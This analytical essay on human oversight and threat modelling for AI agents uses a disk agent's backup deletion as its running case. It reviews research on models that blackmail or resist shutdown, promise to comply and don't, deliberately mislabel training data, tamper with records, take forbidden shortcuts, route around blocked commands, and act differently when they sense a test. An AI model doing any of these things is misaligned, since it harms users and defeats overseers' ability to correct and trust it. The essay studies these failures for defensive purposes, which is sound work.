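Some companies may want to use a second run of the same model to approve deletions, since it is cheaper than a person. Whether that helps depends on why the first run went wrong. If sampling leads the agent to delete wrongly in 5 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, both runs will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. If the model consistently ranks free space above a certain kind of backup, and such backups come up in 5 per cent of jobs, the second run will approve the same wrong deletions and the error rate will stay at 5 per cent. The company therefore needs to know whether the error repeats, which could be due to a faulty ranking or a reproducible bug.

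### Review of the reasoning trace

The value of a reasoning trace depends heavily on how the agent reached its action. If the agent settled on deletion before it began to write, the trace is poor evidence of why it did so. A reviewer can still use the trace to predict the next command, and can check its factual claims, such as that a folder holds only temporary files. But correcting a weak argument in the trace might not change the agent's choice, because the choice may never have depended on that argument. She would learn more about the cause by changing what the agent read before the trace began, for example by rerunning the job without the standing instruction to free space quickly and seeing whether the agent still chooses deletion.

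When an agent commits to an action late in its trace, it is more reasonable to read the trace as an explanation, at least up to the point of commitment. Correcting a false statement before that point could change the outcome. Later rechecks and hedges may look like care but have little effect on the action. Late commitment also causes false alarms, because an automatic monitor may stop the job when the agent mentions deletion only as an option it is about to reject.

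In the experiments, models tended to settle earlier on easier problems, so a company could reasonably expect an agent to commit early on a folder named "temp" and later on one whose purpose it has to piece together from several files. Even then, a trace may leave out something that affected the choice, so a reviewer should treat it as a source of leads to check.

### A log of the options considered

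In one sense, "options considered" means the options that were open to the agent. An ordinary program can record these by logging which tools the agent had, which folders it had listed, and whether it could ask the user. That record is useful after any accident. For example, if the agent had no way to ask the user, the company needs to add one, whatever went on inside the model.

A log of the options an agent weighed is much less useful if the agent didn't weigh any. A developer could require the agent to write down three alternatives before each deletion, but a model that had already settled on deleting would probably produce three plausible alternatives and reject them all. The requirement might still do some good, because the alternatives become part of the text from which the model computes its next step. To test whether they do, the developer could edit the log in some runs where the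 agent is about to delete a backup, adding that deleting a folder of temporary files would free just as much space. Whether the agent switches to the temporary files or still deletes the backup would show whether it is using the log.

### A stop during the task

A stop switch should cut off the agent's access to its tools from outside the model, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the model gives that message enough weight.

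The switch works equally well on a decision and a fault, but someone needs time to use it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, hardly enough for a person watching the screen to understand the command and react. Early commitment makes a trace less trustworthy as an explanation, but it may make a warning more useful if a monitor can detect it. If an agent settles on deletion in the second minute and issues the command in the tenth, an overseer has up to eight minutes to act. If it settles three seconds before the command, only an automatic hold or a delay like the one Railway introduced will work.

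Stopping a job halfway can itself do damage. If an agent is stopped after it moves a database but before it updates the other programs with the new location, the company could be worse off than if the agent had finished. A good stop procedure therefore also returns the system to a working state.

### Reading internal activity

Developers can also monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, said in December 2026 that it had moved from trying to explain models fully to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models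 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra were harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey writes that the team is making progress on tools that translate internal activity into text, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company that relied on them instead of an approval step would be trusting them more than their developers do.

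*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of the language model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the original activity from that description. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that later deleted PocketOS's database, and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

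Training doesn't directly reward these descriptions for being true or even readable, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Like a probe, a description can also reveal information the model never used.

Tools like these affect which records are worth keeping. A model's internal activity depends on the text it has processed, so a developer who has the same model and the exact text of a run can later recompute that activity nearly unchanged. A company that saves only the commands and a summary cannot do this. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the full text would be better evidence of this than a confession the model writes afterwards.

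### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has a duty of human oversight in Article 14. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions;
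- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

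The original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already applies to a particular system therefore depends on whether, and in what form, that proposal was adopted. An agent that tidies a small company's server probably isn't high-risk, though the same model would be if an employer used it to filter job applications.

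The requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not depend on whether the system made a decision in any demanding sense. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, recommendations and decisions among the possible outputs, and Article 14 gives people power over the output whatever it is called. The article does not require a person to approve each action. But nobody can reverse a deletion if no other copy exists, and a stop button is hardly effective oversight if nobody could press it in time. For irreversible actions, the requirements therefore seem to favour a check before the command runs.

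### When human involvement is meaningful

Data protection law also considers whether the human's involvement is meaningful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on the article, a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Similarly, under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

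In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The behavioural tests for agents also work on human reviewers. An evaluator can change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the reviewer's answer changes. Suppose a recruiter confirms 200 automated rejections an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If the evaluator slips 50 plainly wrong rejections into the queue and the recruiter overturns three, the recruiter is adding very little evaluation. This is a better test than counting how often reviewers overrule the software in ordinary work, because a low count could also mean the software is usually right.

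A reviewer's place in the process matters as much as her diligence. If the software hides 900 of 1,000 applicants from a recruiter, her careful choice among the other 100 has no effect on the 900 she never sees. A user has the same problem when an agent asks which of three folders to delete without offering the option of deleting none.

### Microsoft's draft code

Law and approval steps act on a model from outside, but Microsoft is also proposing rules for how its own models should behave. It published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models. The company wasn't yet using it in training, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*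 (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft planned to consult the public, publish a revision towards the end of the year, and use that version to guide model development from 2027.

*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). If the disk agent could free enough space only by deleting something it had no permission to delete, it would have to leave the disk full and report that it had failed.

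A rule like this requires more of the model than an interlock does, because it can work only if training changes how the model ranks failing against finishing. In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a reward of 1 for finishing by permitted means, 0.3 for an honest report of failure, and −1 for a forbidden workaround that she detects. An undetected workaround looks like success, so it also earns 1. If she detects workarounds with probability d, a workaround earns 1 − 2d on average, which is less than 0.3 only when d is above 0.35. Below that detection rate, training favours the forbidden workaround over an honest report of failure.

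The code can be useful without Microsoft showing that its models literally decide. As-if attribution is enough, provided that the models give up on tasks when the only way to finish breaks a rule. A developer can test this by building such tasks and varying how tempting the workaround is. The stop switch should still be outside the model, because a rule against resisting shutdown is only as dependable as the training behind it.

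### Whether official guidance should say that agents decide

Regulators often write that AI agents reason and decide, and some critics think this leads them to regulate the wrong thing. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven official and industry descriptions of agents with the technical documentation of six developers. They object to a European Commission report in which agents "make judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs", and to guidance from New South Wales in which agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". They argue that a language model only predicts tokens, and that its instructions, its permissions and the program around it determine what it can do in the world. Regulators who look for the machine's judgement may neglect these. On their account, autonomy just means that no human has to confirm a command the model writes before the program runs it.

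They are right that permissions are important. They also make a good point against Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal for agents that reason about whether an action would breach a treaty before taking it. Such reasoning may make a breach less likely, but it can't guarantee a refusal, whereas a program that withholds access can.

Osmond and Jego's case against the word "decide" is weaker. It repeats the redescription fallacy, because a model that predicts tokens may still compare its options. Their own definition also describes an agentic system as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". If "perceiving" and "planning" can have a technical sense that doesn't imply a human mind, "deciding" can too.

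Calling something a decider doesn't stop anyone from restricting its permissions. Bank clerks make decisions, and banks still limit how much each clerk can pay out. The UK's data protection regulator says that agents make decisions, and Osmond and Jego quote its warning about giving a system access to more personal data than it needs.

An agent's instructions do not limit its behaviour as strictly as its permissions do. The PocketOS agent confessed that it had violated every principle it was given. A missing permission blocks a command whatever the model computes, but an instruction works only by affecting how the model ranks its options. The disk agent needs permission to delete files to do its job, so unless someone has listed every protected folder in advance, whether the customer's backup survives depends partly on that ranking. Overseers therefore have a reason to test how the agent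 chooses among its options, as well as what it can access.

The criticism does apply to wording that leaves people out. Singapore's framework describes an AI system operating without human oversight as having "full control", although somebody chose to omit the confirmation step. Guidance could still say, for example, that the agent decides which files to delete, but add that the company lets it do so without approval and specify who in the company can change that.

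## What the attribution changes in threat modelling

Before a company can choose controls for its disk agent, it needs a threat model that lists what could destroy a backup, by what route and under what conditions. For example, a disk might fail when no other copy exists, or the agent might delete the backup folder because it has permission and nobody has to approve the command. The company can then estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, and spend money where it prevents the most.

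### Hazards and adversaries

The agent could resemble either a hazard or an adversary, and this affects how much protection a control gives. A failing disk is a hazard because it doesn't respond to defences, so buying a backup disk doesn't make the first one more likely to fail. A thief is an adversary who studies the defences and changes his plan.

Suppose the agent would destroy 100 backups a year across many customers, 60 with the delete command and 40 with a clean-up script that it can also run. The company blocks the delete command for backups. If the losses came from mistyped folder names, the block prevents 60 of them. If the agent was trying to free space and turned to the script whenever the command failed, the block prevents none. In general, if a control blocks a share b of the losses, and the agent finds another route in a share s of the blocked cases, the share of losses that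 remains is

1 − b(1 − s).

With b at 0.6, 40 per cent of the losses remain when s is 0, and 70 per cent when s is 0.5.

A high s doesn't prove that anything made a decision. Floodwater flows around a short wall of sandbags, and engineers plan for this without assuming the water has a goal. But water only runs downhill, while an adversary can take steps that bring no immediate benefit, such as requesting a permission today because it will be useful next week.

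### Measuring the agent's behaviour

The planner also needs to know whether the agent's harmful actions depend on their consequences. If it deletes backups only when the disk is nearly full, a bigger disk would prevent most of the losses, but not those caused by mistyped names. She also needs to know whether the agent behaves the same way in different settings. If it doesn't, a good record in tests is a poor guide to how it will handle next month's jobs.

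Researchers can measure these properties without first agreeing on what a decision is. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, such as dealing with a shortfall in a cloud budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The researchers chose a label for this behaviour that describes the type of action without attributing a cause.

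The models were sensitive to consequences. They took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless for the task than when it was useful. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, their use of forbidden shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 of 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

Their behaviour varied more across models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, took no shortcuts in 168 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent, and it covers only these seven tasks.

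For the formula, the planner would need a slightly different experiment that closes the harmful route, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues closed the permitted one. Their results still suggest an easy control. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced shortcuts from 13 to 4 of 18 runs.

### Four explanations for one deletion

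At least four explanations are possible when the agent deletes a backup. To narrow them down, the company can rerun the job in a copy of its system and change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the reruns should show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information: the agent didn't know that the folder held the only copy | It asks the user once it has this fact | Label backups, and have a program check for other copies |
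| Misread instruction: it took "free disk space" to outrank "ask first" | Facts about the folder change little, but stating which instruction has priority stops the deletions | State the order of priority, and test the wording |
| Unstable choice: deleting and asking were almost equally likely | Identical reruns split, and trivial changes such as the order of the folders alter the result | Hold risky commands for approval, and make the instruction to ask more decisive |
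| A goal at odds with the user's: it ranked something else above what the user wanted | It deletes despite clear facts and instructions, more often when this serves the other goal, and tries another route when one closes | Restrict permissions on every route, keep copies it can't reach, and retrain or replace the model |

Suppose the agent deletes the backup in 30 of 100 reruns. If telling it that no other copy exists cuts this to 2, missing information explains most of the problem. If the number stays near 30 but falls to zero when the instruction to ask takes priority, the problem was in the instructions. The explanations can overlap, and an agent with a belief–action gap may have the right information and still not act on it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "guessed", which fits the first explanation, but a rerun would be better evidence than the agent's own account.

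An agent that deleted the backup out of ignorance may still have decided to delete it, just as a doctor who reads a mislabelled test result still decides on a treatment. Calling the deletion a decision therefore doesn't show which remedy is needed.

### The workplace and shutdown tests

Researchers disagree about which explanation fits the best-known safety tests. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which models acted as assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, models could learn from emails that an employee was having an affair, and they sometimes used this for blackmail to avoid shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threat of replacement alone could lead to harmful actions, as could a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction. Rules in the prompt reduced blackmail but didn't prevent it.

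This seems to support the fourth explanation, but the models may not have treated the situation as real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the samples where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it called it a test. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better, because the two groups are based on the model's own statements. But it does mean that an average over all the samples would be a poor estimate of behaviour in a real company.

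In the 2025 shutdown tests by the research group Palisade, models worked through maths problems until a notice warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The model complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when the researchers instructed it in advance to allow a shutdown, and to 100 per cent when they added that this took priority over the maths. It remained at 100 per cent even when they told the model that a newer one would replace it.

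The 7 per cent figure exaggerates the original problem, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early. The rise to 100 per cent is still strong evidence for the second explanation, but it doesn't rule out rare exceptions. A run of 1,000 successes is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million jobs.

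Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions usually reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance in one model, Grok 4, rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead gives 67 per cent for Grok 4 under a clarified instruction and 2 per cent under the strictest one, and argues that the problem lay largely with this one model out of thirteen. The figures may differ because Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt, which would be further evidence that the behaviour is unstable.

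Google DeepMind concludes that the test is better evidence of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intended harm, than of a model pursuing its own agenda. This distinction resembles the one between a hazard and an adversary, but a model that has misread its instructions can still adapt to defences, because it is trying to finish the task as it understands it. Until somebody corrects the misreading, a planner may have to treat the model as she would an adversary.

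In the discussion below the post, one critic argued that this is the danger, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system stays on. A model with no lasting wish to survive could still work out, in each new task, that avoiding shutdown is useful. One of the researchers replied that such a model is much safer than one with a goal of its own, because the user can add a constraint that overrides the task. That reply depends on whether people can write constraints that cover situations they haven't foreseen. It is easy to tell the disk agent never to delete a backup, but nobody can list every other way it might harm a customer.

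### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this field with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right ones. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, and in it he begged for an orange.

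Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want. They argue that much of it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describes results as though the models had intentions. They point out that Anthropic's blackmail scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. On the shutdown tests, where models waver between finishing their maths and shutting down, they note that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

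The criticism of the controls is convincing, and the shutdown reanalysis shows how much a good control can change the interpretation. The dessert example is less helpful to a planner. It shows that wavering isn't evidence of a hostile goal, but an agent that wavers over a customer's only backup can still destroy it. The comparison of a model with an actor has the same limitation. An actor's performance as a gangster is little evidence of his own desires, but an agent that plays a villain with working tools instead of props can do real damage.

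### Tests of 2026 models

Newer studies have more of the controls that the critics wanted. In the *SurvAIval* tests, a simulated person gave an agent a choice about its own future, such as whether to shut down or to hand its work to a replacement. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and make no claim about intent. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, they found it in 26.4 per cent of episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

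The definition includes some behaviour that a customer might welcome. In 43 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases, the agent handed the choice back to the person, which counted as delay because the person had already delegated it. It is more worrying that in 35 per cent of all the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

Different causes also needed different remedies. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of episodes, while cases in which it cited its task stayed at 12 per cent. Giving it less autonomy, or making the work less likely to fail without it, roughly halved the cases in which it cited its task. Some of this behaviour seems to protect other people. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes,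 but in 54 per cent when that memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Hesitation is appropriate there, and the disk agent should have hesitated too.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Anthropic's workplace study, contains the clearest test of sensitivity to consequences. Models labelled transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4 per cent. When the prompt reversed the use of the two labels, with the same transcripts and correct answers, these rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent.

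Stricter labelling rules also show what can happen when a harmful option is blocked. They cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6 per cent of calls, mostly because it refused to. It had switched from a harmful response to a permitted one, so a planner who blocks an option needs to know what the agent does instead, as well as how often it switches. These rates aren't a fair basis for ranking developers, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

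In another of their scenarios, a company founder asked for help that would hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs. In the run they describe most fully, it never mentioned that it might be concealing fraud. In others, it recognised the problem and refused, or warned investors without permission. Lynch and colleagues say that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and goes ahead, but GPT-5.5 seems to have done both in this scenario.

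*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains the original blackmail without assuming a settled hostile goal. Safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chat without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned from stories about AI. Training on scenarios similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

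A model can also score low because it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. This result comes from an intervention, whereas the earlier comparison relied on what Claude Opus 4 stated. A planner who puts zero in her threat model because of such a score may be relying on behaviour that changes when the agent can tell it is in a workplace and not a test.

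### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models as insider risks. According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), his concern is that a model trusted with a company's systems could do damage by making a mistake or because an attacker had taken control of it, not that models are malicious. Companies already give powerful insiders an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants similar controls outside the model, including tamper-proof records and a way for an authorised person to stop the model mid-task.

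The proposal doesn't assume that models decide anything. A model's mistake can be a hazard without being a decision, and when an attacker takes over a model, a planner has to anticipate the attacker's decisions. Some of the controls would also be useful against a model that pursued its own goal. For instance, a record that nobody can alter protects against tampering by the model as well as by an outsider. The rule that no model should check its own work would also help, although a different model may share the first one's objection to a task, as the labelling experiment suggests.

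The comparison with human insiders has limits. Companies deter employee theft partly by threatening dismissal, but threatening an agent may backfire. In *SurvAIval*, agents that faced permanent deletion blocked the outcome their principal needed in 24 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent when they faced only restriction. In *Instrumental Choices*, a similar threat had no clear effect. Thousands of runs of one model may also rank their options the same way on the same day, whereas an employee's grudge usually affects one office. Treating the disk agent as an insider would limit what it can delete but wouldn't prompt anyone to label the backups.

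### The cost of each mistake

A planner can mistake a fault in the agent for a choice that it will pursue by other routes if blocked, or make the opposite mistake. Suppose that securing every route to the backups costs $20,000 a year more than blocking only the delete command, and would prevent expected losses of $500,000 if the agent switches routes. The wider controls are then worth buying if the chance that it switches is above 4 per cent. Withdrawing the agent, at a cost of $300,000 in lost work, would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 60 per cent.

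Summerfield and colleagues consider the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence for scheming because it could be catastrophic. They reply that scientists should assess the evidence without bias, and that claims that aren't credible damage the whole field. They are right about how to decide what to believe, but a company can act on a small probability without exaggerating it, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down.

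Wrongly attributing an adaptive choice to the agent can do more harm than wasting money on unnecessary controls, because the remedies for different causes sometimes conflict. A company that suspects its agent of working against it may tell the agent less about which folders matter and how they are protected. If the agent deleted the backup because it lacked information, this makes another deletion more likely. The company may also retrain or replace the model when adding one line to its instructions would have been enough.

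Mistaking a decision for a lack of information is usually harder to discover than the reverse. If the agent only lacked information, a few reruns with the right facts will show that. If the agent changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, or a monitoring model shares its objection to a task, the company may see nothing wrong for months. It may believe that blocking the delete command solved the problem until the agent uses the clean-up script to delete a backup.
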